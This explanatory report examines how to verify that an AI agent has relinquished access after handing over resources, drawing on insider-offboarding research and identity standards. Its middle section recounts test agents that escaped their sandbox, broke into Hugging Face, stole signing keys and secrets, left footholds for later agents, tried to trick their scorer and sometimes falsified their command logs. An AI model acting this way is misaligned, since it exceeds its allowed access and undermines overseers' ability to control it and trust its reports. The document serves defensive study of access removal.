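# Verifying that an AI agent has given up access after handing over resources

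## What does it mean for an AI agent to give up access?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out by operating other software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such systems as capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". Besides the model, an agent has tools it can call, data sources, a memory and some way of planning its work, and some agents can start further agents to take over part of a job, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government cyber agencies.

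Much of this work leaves something running, such as a website, a database or a nightly task. To build these on other companies' computers, an agent needs accounts and secret keys so that those computers accept its requests. Until recently, a person obtained these and pasted them in. On April 30, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, began letting agents open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive a secret key for putting code online. A person must accept the terms of service, but no other human step is required. The payment company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and by default caps the agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider.

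A handoff transfers control over resources from the agent that built or ran them to a new owner. Cloudflare has added a simple version, described by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. An agent can put an application online in a temporary account that does not yet belong to anyone, then pass its user a link to claim the account. If the user does so within 60 minutes, the account and its databases become the user's; otherwise Cloudflare deletes them. Cloudflare's technical documentation, *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, warns that anyone with the link can claim the account. It adds that claiming does not give the platform that created the account permanent access to it. It does not specify whether the claim cancels the agent's temporary key at once or leaves it to expire.

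An agent has relinquished a resource when it can no longer use or affect it, except as the new owner allows. Any other way of using or affecting the resource that remains after the handoff is residual access. Whether the agent has residual access probably matters little if its key expires soon anyway, but most handoffs have no built-in time limit, so the new owner needs to know.

### The vocabulary of access

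A credential is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password. A token is a credential that a service issues to a program or person, often for a limited time and purpose. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service's application programming interface (API), the part of the service that other programs can call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes fixed API keys as bearer secrets, which means that anyone with a copy can use the key and the service cannot tell them from the intended agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to tie agents' keys to hardware, describes broad, copyable secrets like these as the worst kind of credential and the kind that agents get today. A signing key is a more powerful secret, because its holder can use it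 to make new credentials that other systems will accept.

Three of the terms describe ways of ending access. Revocation declares a credential or permission invalid before it expires. Rotation replaces a secret with a new one, and the system then stops accepting the old one. Deprovisioning removes an identity and all its entitlements. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) argues that a decommissioned agent needs deprovisioning because revoking its current credentials leaves its identity in place. The removal has to reach every connected system.

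None of this is settled practice for agents. Booth and colleagues include how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among the questions on which NIST wanted public comment. Surapani and colleagues consider revocation harder for agents than for departing staff because so many events can call for it, such as a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a changed model, a leaked credential or a corrupted memory.

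Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another person, program or agent. The usual advice is to pass on less authority than one has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent pass on only the access the sub-task requires, and *AI Identity* (2026) recommends that each delegation step narrow the set of permitted actions.

Persistence means that access survives measures meant to end it, such as a restart, a password change or a clean-up. A backdoor is a hidden feature of software, hardware or a model that gives someone access or influence the owner does not know about. The first definition in NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor*, "an undocumented way of gaining access", does not require intent, so it would include a login that a developer forgot to document.

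### An online shop changes hands

For example, an agent might set up the cloud service (rented computers reached over the internet) behind a small online shop. It creates one administrator account, which can change anything in the service. It creates two API keys, one for the order database and one for the company that processes card payments, and one signing key, which the service uses to make login tokens for customers and staff. It schedules a nightly job that copies the day's orders to a backup. It starts a helper agent to answer customers' emails and lets it look up orders. It also writes the shop's code and saves notes for itself on what it did and how. When the shop opens, the agent hands everything over to the shopkeeper.

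Suppose the agent reports that it is finished and its session ends. It may still have any of four things.

One is permission: some system still accepts it. The administrator password works, or the payment company still honors the key.

Another is means, where something else acts for the agent. The nightly job might send a second copy of the orders to an address that the agent chose. The helper might still take instructions from the agent, or the code might contain a hidden feature. In any of these cases, the agent could give back every credential it ever had and still affect the shop. Computer security theorists draw a related distinction between permission and authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) takes this distinction from Mark Miller's thesis and tries to make it formal. For agents, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and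 Zhang, 2026) uses "permission" for a specific operation that a policy allows, and "authority" for all the resources that someone may reach and the effects that they may produce.

The agent may also retain knowledge. It has seen the passwords, the customers' addresses and perhaps a weakness in the discount form that it never repaired. Much of this knowledge will be in the saved notes and session logs, outside the model. *AI Identity* locates an agent's identity in its configuration and running state, meaning its instructions, tools and credentials. Ending one session therefore does little to ensure that the agent has given up access, because a fresh copy of the same model, given the same notes, could continue where the old one stopped.

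Finally, an agent might regain access through ordinary skill. Even an agent that had never seen the shop might find a way in. Surapani and colleagues cite experiments in which agents carried out complex attacks when they had suitable tools.

A handoff can end permission completely, because the service accepts or rejects the agent's requests, and the new owner either controls the service or can ask its provider to act. It can also end the agent's means of access, by stopping the job, dismissing the helper and removing the hidden feature, if the new owner knows they exist. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted.

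Knowledge is different because a handoff can make some of it useless but cannot erase it. Once the shopkeeper changes a password, the remembered one no longer works, and once the form is repaired, a remembered weakness in it can't be used either. But a remembered customer list stays just as useful. Zhou and Zhang note that revocation cannot recall information that somebody has already received.

A handoff cannot remove an agent's skill. Any equally able agent poses the same danger to the shop, and ordinary security is the protection against it. It is therefore reasonable to ask that the agent keep no permission or means of access, and that the secrets it remembers no longer work, but not that a return be impossible. The line between skill and means is not perfectly sharp, since an agent that built the shop knows its layout and would presumably need less skill than a stranger to get back in.

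### Neglect, usefulness and intent

Access can remain because nobody thought to remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in most organizations, developers create long-lived credentials for service accounts (the identities given to programs) and embed them in configuration files, where nobody reviews them again. An agent leaves access behind in the same way if it makes a key to test the payment page and never deletes it.

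An agent can also keep access because it helps with a task. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent that aims to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to keep the shop online might keep a spare key for repairs. This need not be deceptive, and the agent might mention the key if someone asked.

An agent may also keep access on purpose, so that people cannot shut it out. The same guidance warns of agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. How often agents do either outside of tests is a separate factual question.

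The shopkeeper needs to check whether any access that should have ended still works, regardless of whether the agent forgot a key or hid it deliberately. A forgotten key gives the same access as a hidden one, and because it is a bearer secret, anyone who has it can use it. Even if the agent never uses the forgotten key again, a thief who finds it in an old configuration file still can.

Motive does matter for other purposes. A developer needs to know it to train a better agent. It also affects how far the shopkeeper can rely on the agent's own list of what it made, because a careless agent leaves out items at random, while a deceptive one leaves out the items that give it access.

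### What the new owner has to account for

The shopkeeper cannot revoke everything, because the shop needs its payment key and nightly backup to run. Some items have to keep working under new control, while others have to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the same point about agents that outlive the session in which a user authorized them, stating that organizations need a clear policy on whether the agents' credentials expire, transfer or require fresh authorization. The agent in the example leaves eight items behind.

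| Item | What the agent could retain through it | What the new owner must account for |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | Permission | Who can log in or reset the password, and which sessions are still open |
| API key for the order database | Permission | Where copies of the key exist, and which programs use it |
| API key for the payment company | Permission at an outside company | The same, plus anything the agent set up there with the key |
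| Signing key | Permission, in unlimited supply | Every credential that the agent made with it, and any copy that could make more |
| Nightly job | Means | What it runs, which credential it uses and where the results go |
| Helper agent | Means | What authority it received, whose instructions it follows and whether it started helpers of its own |
| The shop's code | Means | Whether it does anything that the owner does not know of |
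| Saved notes | Knowledge | Which secrets, customer details and weaknesses they record, and where copies exist |

A list of this kind, called an inventory, covers every account, credential, job, service and helper through which the agent could act. Eight items is a short inventory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that found several dozen machine identities for every human identity in a typical enterprise.

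### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One working route is enough to show that the agent still has access, such as an old administrator password that opens the control panel the day after the handoff. Showing that the agent has no access requires ruling out every route. If the service rejects the old password, the shopkeeper learns that this password did not work on that service that day, but learns nothing about a third API key that nobody mentioned.

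Let *R* be the set of all routes by which the agent could still affect the shop, and *L* the set of routes on the owner's inventory. Residual access exists if any route in *R* is open. Closing every route in *L* rules out residual access only if *L* contains all of *R*. Testing the eight routes on the shopkeeper's inventory, however many times, gives almost no information about whether there is a ninth.

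*R* can also grow after the owner has drawn up the list. Anyone with a copy of the signing key can make a new token, and a helper can start another helper. The inventory therefore has to cover anything that can create routes, as well as the existing routes. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar inventory, which would go beyond credentials to record which tools each agent can call, which other agents it can create, and which person or organization is responsible for it. They worry about what they call shadow agents, which use an organization's tools without being registered. These agents are missing from the inventory, and the services they call may receive only a generic key.

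*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes three possible verdicts that reflect this asymmetry: live work is known to remain, the evidence is incomplete, or everything within a stated and complete inventory is closed. A timeout never counts as success. The third verdict depends on the inventory actually being complete. For the shop, the agent is the obvious party to write that inventory, because it created the items and may be the only one that knows of them all.

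## Have AI agents left access behind?

AI agents have left access behind. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left accounts, keys, running programs and files in several places, and both companies have described publicly how they removed these. This was not a handoff, because nobody had asked the agents to give anything up.

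### The first clean-up

OpenAI had to clean up twice after its agents took over an internal package store, a server that keeps copies of programs and from which the agents installed software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first takeover to June 26, when agents gained administrator rights and created two administrator accounts of their own. They also installed add-ons that let them keep running commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

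On July 4 the agents' traffic caused a server outage. Responders investigating it found an unauthorized administrator account, unauthorized repositories (storage areas for packages), the add-ons and some changed settings. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began using a fresh server on July 6. They also stopped giving new test runs the shared credential that the agents had misused. Testing resumed on July 7, and just after midnight on July 8 agents were on the open internet again.

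The second escape does not seem to have depended on anything left in the old server, because the agents used a different weakness. But OpenAI had trained the models involved during a period when agents could use the package store to reach the internet and leave each other messages, and the new agents found ways to do both again. A fresh server removes old accounts and keys, but it doesn't change what a model has learned. So the first clean-up may have removed all the leftover access, and agents still escaped again less than two days later.

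### A key that other agents found

On July 13, agents broke into the new server as well and took the signing key for its administrator tokens. They left key material, and code for using it, in a part of the package store that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in. Six days later, agents in a separate test run found the key material and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted. OpenAI points out that agents able to do this did not need to keep a program running on the server.

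The agents that regained access on July 19 ran on a different internal model from the agents that had stolen the key. That model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but its later training was different. An owner who had made sure the original agents never ran again would still have been exposed.

OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft when this happened, so it had not tried to revoke anything. The episode shows residual access, but not whether that access would have survived a clean-up, although a stolen signing key can remain usable after any one token is revoked. Deleting the copy of the key in the package store would not have been enough, because agents had also sent the key to a site outside OpenAI. On July 9, agents had also obtained tokens for the package store that lacked administrator rights but were valid for a year.

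Leftover access also led to more access. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept credentials for its research systems. These included master keys for the package store and credentials for the company's security monitoring. A careful owner would then want to replace all 956 secrets.

### What it took to remove it

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at midday on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They did most of the itemized removal in the first hours of July 20.

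| What the agents left | What it could give an agent | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 administrator accounts | Permission | Removed them |
| Signing-key material in the package store | Permission, in unlimited supply | Blocked research jobs from the store, then took it out of that environment altogether |
| Six workloads (running programs) | Means | Terminated them |
| 311 repositories used for messages | Knowledge, passed on to later agents | Disabled them |
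| An altered software image under a trusted name | Means, if a later job ran it | Found no evidence that any job had |
| Files in an outside company's customer account | Knowledge and credentials | Preserved copies and began removing the files |

Besides using this list, OpenAI began a full rebuild of the affected cluster (a group of computers run as one), its cloud environment, its database and its storage. A rebuild also removes changes that nobody has listed. OpenAI temporarily blocked all outbound network access for jobs in that research environment. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the Hugging Face intrusion, and of models derived from it.

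Even OpenAI's list of its own models was incomplete. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that model family was shut down. On July 29, they found one more version, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed it on its own computers for six days during an emergency, and there is no suggestion that an agent had hidden it.

OpenAI writes that it reimaged "known compromised worker nodes" and removed "known footholds", phrases that cover only what it had found. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings. The plan of action concentrates on the future, with tighter isolation, more sensors, tripwires that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses. OpenAI does not state that no access remained, or describe a test that would show it. It does give reasons to think that any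 forgotten access would be of little use, since it was replacing the compromised systems, had shut down the agents and had closed most of the network routes.

It would have been hard to do much better by inspecting the files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On July 20, OpenAI copied one section of the package store, and that copy alone held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million were entries in the agents' message system. Based on a sample, the investigators judged that ordinary use accounted for less than 5% of the rest.

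### Why Hugging Face replaced more than it had to

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported that the company had rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and rotated the affected credentials, and then begun "a broader precautionary rotation of secrets". It also advised users to rotate their own access tokens. Rebuilding was probably unavoidable, because the agents had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of a longer report that Hugging Face released on July 27.

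The first rotation covered the credentials on Hugging Face's inventory, which were those it had reason to think the agents had touched. The second covered credentials about which it had no such evidence. That second rotation would have been unnecessary if the company had been sure its inventory was complete, so it acted as though there might be gaps. It needn't have had a specific suspicion, since replacing a secret is often less work than investigating it.

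It had good reason to, because a simple search of the logs turned up only 25% of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered, noze reports. The agents had encoded their traffic, and investigators found the rest only once they could decode it. A company that rotated only the secrets found by the simple search would have believed it had replaced them all while three quarters were still working.

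The investigators also depended on records that the agents had left behind. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover". Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from an outside computer while it was stopping the intrusion, pieced the actions together from them, and checked the results against its own logs. Without the agents' logs, the inventory would presumably have been shorter, and nobody would have known by how much.

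One outside check on the inventory happened by accident. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face for help in revoking them. Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), and that reply is how OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. According to OpenAI's more precise account, Hugging Face had already rotated two of the credentials. The inventory was right about those two, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

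A wide rotation replaces the secrets that the company knows it has, but not credentials that agents have made for themselves. According to noze, the agents had also taken a signing key from Hugging Face and used it to make valid tokens, so the rotation had to include that key to be of much use. Rotation also does not undo changes to software, so Hugging Face had to check for those separately. The agents had gained the ability to change its source code, but a review found no unauthorized changes, and the published packages matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Checking digests reveals whether someone has altered a file, but no similar check reveals whether someone has copied a password.

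HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* (2026) analyzes more than 500 files that the agents had placed in public repositories. Either company can make any of its passwords in these files useless by rotating them but, as with the shop's customer list, rotation cannot make the rest of the contents private again.

All of this information comes from the companies involved or from people summarizing their statements. noze notes that no outside forensic analysis has confirmed Hugging Face's account. METR's investigation doesn't provide that confirmation, because OpenAI's clean-up and the July 19 events were outside its scope.

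### What the agents were after

Hugging Face at first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues revised this on August 26. They had begun with about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI later gave them more, for a total of roughly 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 of them found each other through the package store, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators believe the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

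The evidence that most of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer is decent but not conclusive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. However, AI models classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. OpenAI's own report gives a simpler account, that the agents were looking for the solutions.

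On either account, the agents were trying to get a high score, and keeping access for its own sake is not among the motives given. Most of what they left behind was a by-product, but they left some of it on purpose to help other agents. One agent with little budget left sent a file of notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget. Others wrote scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues counted 351 messages connected with these scripts. In the investigators' paraphrase, an agent setting one up reasoned that it would never see the result and that doing this would be altruistic. The agent that first proposed the idea deleted its own script minutes before finishing because it thought the script might make it fail its task.

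An agent can therefore leave working access behind even if it doesn't want to return. This resembles the spare key for repairs in the shop example, except that the agents here meant to help one another, and no owner had a use for the result.

The transcripts also show how three agents responded on July 13 when they noticed that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working. One considered making a new token, found that it lacked the access and decided to wait. Another took the error message as a sign of overload and also decided to wait. A third told the other agents that the credential was dead. None of the three took the revocation as a reason to stop, but these are only excerpts that the investigators chose as illustrations.

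In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified the record of which commands it ran. A new owner who planned to rely on an agent's own record of its work should probably worry more about this finding. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, with no mention of human readers. Wijk and colleagues add that they could have missed subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received, and neither document explains whether they do.

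### Agents that nobody switched off

Most leftover access probably has more ordinary origins, such as businesses setting up agents and then no longer using them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures on such agents that the security company Arrakis published in October 2026. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' working systems over 12 weeks and noted when each had last run. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections to company systems.

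The 60-day figure overstates the neglect because some agents run only once a quarter and could look dormant between runs. A quarterly agent would normally have run at least once in 180 days, so the 180-day figure of 44% is a better estimate, although it may also include a few agents that run once a year.

Around a quarter of the dormant agents would still start when they received a web request from outside the company, without verifying who had sent it. Once started, an agent has all the access it had when it last ran. Among all the agents in the study, 19% used keys or tokens that never expire and that someone had written into their configuration. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, explains the neglect by saying that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

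Arrakis is a security company, so it gains when businesses worry about forgotten agents. Its sample consists of its own customers, who may be more careful than other companies or may have come to Arrakis because they had a problem. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. The broad finding is easier to believe, because an agent keeps its access unless the company removes it. The figures also describe only what access exists, and Pogorelec mentions no case of anyone using a dormant agent to do harm.

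The companies in the survey had set up the agents for themselves and never passed them to a new owner, so the survey, like the July incident, is not about handoffs. A business that took over such a system would inherit its dormant agents, and according to Baron, there might be nobody left to ask about them.

### No documented false surrender

An agent makes a false surrender if it declares that it has given up its access but knowingly keeps a way back in. The July agents had no chance to do this, because OpenAI shut down their runs, Hugging Face locked them out, and nobody asked them to hand anything over or list what they had made. Their conduct is good evidence that agents leave access behind and that removing it takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a request to give access up.

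Neither company's account nor METR's describes an agent falsely claiming to have given up access, and there appears to be no documented case elsewhere. The closest incident in the July record involved a different kind of deception. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent-looking description. An agent willing to do that might also claim to have given up a key it had kept.

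The absence of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Companies also do not publish everything they find. More importantly, an agent's false claim to have given up access can be discovered only if someone asks it to give up that access, records its answer and later finds a route that still works. If most companies remove no access when an agent falls idle, few of them are likely to have asked.

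## How is a departing person's access removed, and does this work for agents?

Few companies have asked an AI agent to give up its access, but almost every employer has had to remove a departing person's access, a process called offboarding. Much of the research on how offboarding fails comes from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insiders since 2001. An insider is anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's systems, including former staff and contractors. By 2021 CERT had collected more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted an insider or found them liable.

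### Offboarding step by step

*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) sets out CERT's advice. When an employee resigns or is dismissed, the human resources department tells the other departments, and a checklist states who must do each task, who must verify it and by when. Whoever completes a task initials it, and the finished checklist goes back to human resources before the employee leaves.

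The checklist depends on an existing inventory. The guide tells employers to keep track of every account and piece of equipment they give each person, and to audit the accounts on all their systems. An employer who starts the list on the last day has to rely on the departing employee's memory and honesty.

Administrators then close the person's accounts, including network logins, email, cloud services, backup accounts and company social media. People with privileged access, meaning powers beyond an ordinary user's, often know passwords that they share with colleagues. When one of them leaves, the employer also has to change every shared password, including those for service accounts, test accounts and network devices such as routers.

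The departing person also returns laptops, phones, keys, badges and devices that generate login codes, and staff check them against the inventory. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these items reduces the risk of an attack but doesn't eliminate it.

An employer can't take back what someone knows, so it relies on promises. Human resources reviews any nondisclosure agreement with the departing person. It also tells the remaining staff that the person has left, because the person might otherwise persuade a former colleague to open a door or share confidential information.

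The last step is monitoring. CERT recommends reviewing at least 30 days of the person's activity before the departure and 30 days after it, or 90 days if the records exist. Reviewers look mainly for company data sent to private email accounts or to competitors.

The guide claims only that this work "should increase an organization's confidence" that former staff can no longer get in.

### What the sabotage figures show

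*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, examined 49 acts of computer sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. Former employees and contractors committed 59% of them.

In 26% of the cases, a former insider got in because the employer had never disabled their access. In another 31%, the attack happened even though the employer had disabled the attacker's access. The other 43% of attackers still had authorized access. Employers had therefore disabled access for slightly more than half of the attackers who should no longer have had it.

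A third of the attackers used someone else's username and password, 20% used an unauthorized account they had created, and others used shared accounts. These figures include current staff, but they help explain why closing one account so often failed to end a person's access.

Disabling accounts may still prevent some attacks. The study covers only attacks that took place, so it could not include any that a closed account prevented. Keeney and colleagues also warn that their cases may not be typical, because organizations are often reluctant to report insider sabotage.

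A later analysis has similar problems. *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis* (Flynn, Clark and colleagues, conference paper, 2013) looked at 46 sabotage cases from CERT's files, some of which may also be in the earlier study. In 27 of them, the records showed whether the insider had access after leaving, and in 17 of those (63%) the insider did.

Flynn and colleagues call their results inconclusive because they had few cases, the people who coded them had not passed a test of whether they agreed with each other, and there were no comparable data on people who had not committed sabotage. To show why such a baseline matters, they cite an earlier finding that 30% of saboteurs had previously been arrested, which is about the same as the rate among all American adults by age 23. Likewise, the 63% does not show how many departing employees keep some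 access, or how few of those misuse it.

They also knew of no earlier attempt to test their recommended procedure, which closely resembles the steps above. The advice on offboarding is therefore based on a long record of failures and on common sense, with little measurement of how well it works when employers follow it.

The dates in the 2013 analysis give some support for watching former staff closely for a few months. Eight attacks began on the day the person left, and all but two of those with known dates fell within 141 days of the departure. But 141 days is longer than CERT's 90 days. In one case from the guide, a systems administrator resigned after his employer ignored a security flaw he had reported. Six months later, he used an email account the company had never closed to tell 5,600 of its customers about the flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and the company went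 out of business shortly afterward.

### Four failures

CERT publishes its cases without names, but they come from court records, investigators' files and news reports.

The simplest failure is not closing the departing person's account. Gardner and colleagues describe an employer that dismissed its IT director but left his administrator account in place with the same password. About a month later, he used it to delete roughly 1,000 files from the organization's web server, which an outside company hosted.

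Another employer disabled a systems administrator's account as soon as it dismissed him, but overlooked his remote access through the firewall and did not change the root password, which gives full control of a system. He got back in after business hours and put the system out of action for three days. Keeney and colleagues judge that closing either gap might have prevented this.

In a third case, the inventory was incomplete. A man who installed software and gave technical support resigned after a period of open hostility, and the owner let him keep his email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used bogus accounts he had created to change all the administrative passwords and delete the billing system. A list of the accounts the company had given him would not have included the bogus ones.

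The fourth employer could have removed every account and still suffered the loss. At this defense manufacturer, one administrator had built and run the computer network alone. He moved the software that controlled production onto a single server and pressed a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for mistreating his colleagues, a hidden program he had planted deleted the only remaining copy. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. In the terms used for the online shop, he still had the means to act after losing permission.

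Another of Keeney and colleagues' cases is closer to a handoff. An organization hired a consultant to set up its network, and after his contract ended he could still log in to the administrator account. The new administrator noticed someone probing the network and tightened its security, but the consultant, who had designed the network, got in again and compromised more accounts.

### Carrying the steps over to an agent

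For the shop, CERT's steps would translate roughly as follows.

| Step | Departing employee | Agent that built the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Resignation or dismissal | The handoff, if somebody declares one |
| Inventory | Records kept since the person was hired | Mostly the agent's own list |
| Accounts | Logins, email, cloud services | The administrator account, and any account opened with outside companies |
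| Shared secrets | Passwords that colleagues also know | Both API keys and the signing key |
| Equipment | Laptop, badge, keys | Saved notes, which the agent can copy before returning |
| Notice | Remaining staff | The helper agent, the payment company, suppliers |
| Monitoring | 30 to 90 days | No known period of higher risk |

Revoking accounts and shared secrets works well for agents too, because a service rejects a revoked key no matter who or what presents it. Knowing when to revoke them is harder. Human resources records an employee's departure, but an agent often just stops receiving work, so companies end up with dormant agents whose credentials are still valid. Even a deliberate retirement can be gradual. According to *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants after finding that it was biased against women, but a reduced version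 reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018.

It may also be unclear whose account to close. Surapani and colleagues point out that the software choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. The credential to revoke might then belong to the user, who still needs it. Other credentials might not be in any company directory. South warns that some services let any agent software register itself and obtain credentials without a link to a developer, an organization or anyone else accountable. Suppliers of identity software now sell systems for managing agents like staff, but these systems do not yet work together well, so one agent may need a separate identity in each.

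If fifty copies of an agent share a key to a service, revoking the key locks them all out at once, which no employer could do with fifty employees. But the owner cannot tell from the key which copy did what, and any copy that has obtained its own key can keep using it.

The threat of prosecution also applies differently to agents. Of the insiders in Keeney and colleagues' study, 90% faced criminal charges, but 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be. The 85% figure is not good evidence that deterrence is weak, because anyone deterred by the threat of prison would not be in the sample. Nobody can imprison an agent or sue it for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, but people can take legal action against the company responsible. On November 16, 2026, California took the OpenAI Foundation to court over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state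 alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). Cases like this give developers a reason to remove access properly, but it is unclear whether they would affect how an agent behaves.

People also often give employers some warning. Among the insiders in the 2005 study, 80% had already drawn attention through behavior such as lateness or arguments with coworkers, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents. CERT therefore advises employers to treat departing workers with respect, so that fewer of them bear a grudge. The agents in the July incident were mostly trying to get a better score, so there was no grudge for a manager to notice or defuse.

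In other respects agents should be easier than people. An agent acts by sending requests to other software, so its operator could in principle record everything it does, including every account it creates. By contrast, an employee can learn a colleague's password by watching them type. In practice, though, services often log an agent's request as though the user had made it, according to South. He recommends credentials that identify both the user and the agent, so the log can show which of them acted. The operator also has to keep the log where the agent can't change it, since some of the July agents falsified the record of their own commands.

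An operator can also give an agent credentials that expire quickly. Reissuing an employee's badge every hour would be impractical, but software can renew an agent's credentials automatically. South describes a standard called SPIFFE that allows this, in which the operator's system replaces a program's short-lived identities while the program runs. Once the operator stops renewing an agent's credentials, they expire, including any that everyone has forgotten.

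This is probably the biggest advantage agents have over people in offboarding, but it has limits. SPIFFE relies on the operator controlling the computers on which the agent runs, so it does not extend easily to other organizations and would not cover the shop's key for the payment company. Some tasks also last longer than the credential, so the agent needs a way to renew it, and the new owner has to remove that too. Expiry also does not affect accounts that the agent created while its credential still worked, like the bogus accounts in the third case.

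### Rules and proposals for retiring agents

Existing offboarding standards are mainly about people. Gardner and colleagues match their steps to the personnel termination control in NIST's catalog of security controls and to the section on removing access rights in the international standard ISO 27002. US federal agencies must apply NIST's catalog. Most private companies follow these standards by choice, or because a contract or regulator requires it. The draft NIST paper by Booth and colleagues sets no requirements for agents.

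The OpenID Foundation's white paper comes closest to describing a technical procedure. Many companies already use a protocol called SCIM to remove a person's access to connected applications when human resources records their departure. An experimental draft would extend SCIM to agents. Each agent would have its own entry listing its owners and group memberships. Deleting the entry would send every connected system an instruction to remove the agent and its entitlements. Naming owners would also help with the complaint that nobody removes idle agents because nobody owns them.

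South writes that the deletion would guarantee the removal of everything the agent was entitled to. That seems too strong. The deletion can reach only connected systems and the entitlements they have recorded, so it would miss a key the agent had created for itself at an outside company. Even a connected system may keep accepting an old credential for a while.

Frimpong's proposal is about retiring AI systems more generally. He uses "AI debris" for what remains in an institution after it withdraws a system, such as distorted records, lost skills and unresolved complaints. His main documented example is the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection system, which contributed to false accusations against about 26,000 families. By 2021, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

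He proposes a protocol of thirteen steps, numbered 0 to 12. None of them revokes credentials, so an organization could complete them all while the system's keys still worked. Three of the steps would help with access, though. Step 0 requires a signed decision to withdraw the system, which is meant to prevent "silent abandonment" and would give an agent the departure date it otherwise lacks. Step 1 preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, and step 9 names an officer responsible for any remaining risk. However, preserving records could conflict with removing access. The shop agent's saved notes may be the best evidence of what it built, but they may also contain passwords, and archiving them would create another copy to protect.

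Frimpong doubts organizations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because it asks them to document their own failures. He thinks large customers or regulators would have to require it, and that honest reports would need legal protection, as they have in aviation. He gives two illustrative cases but reports no trial of the protocol.

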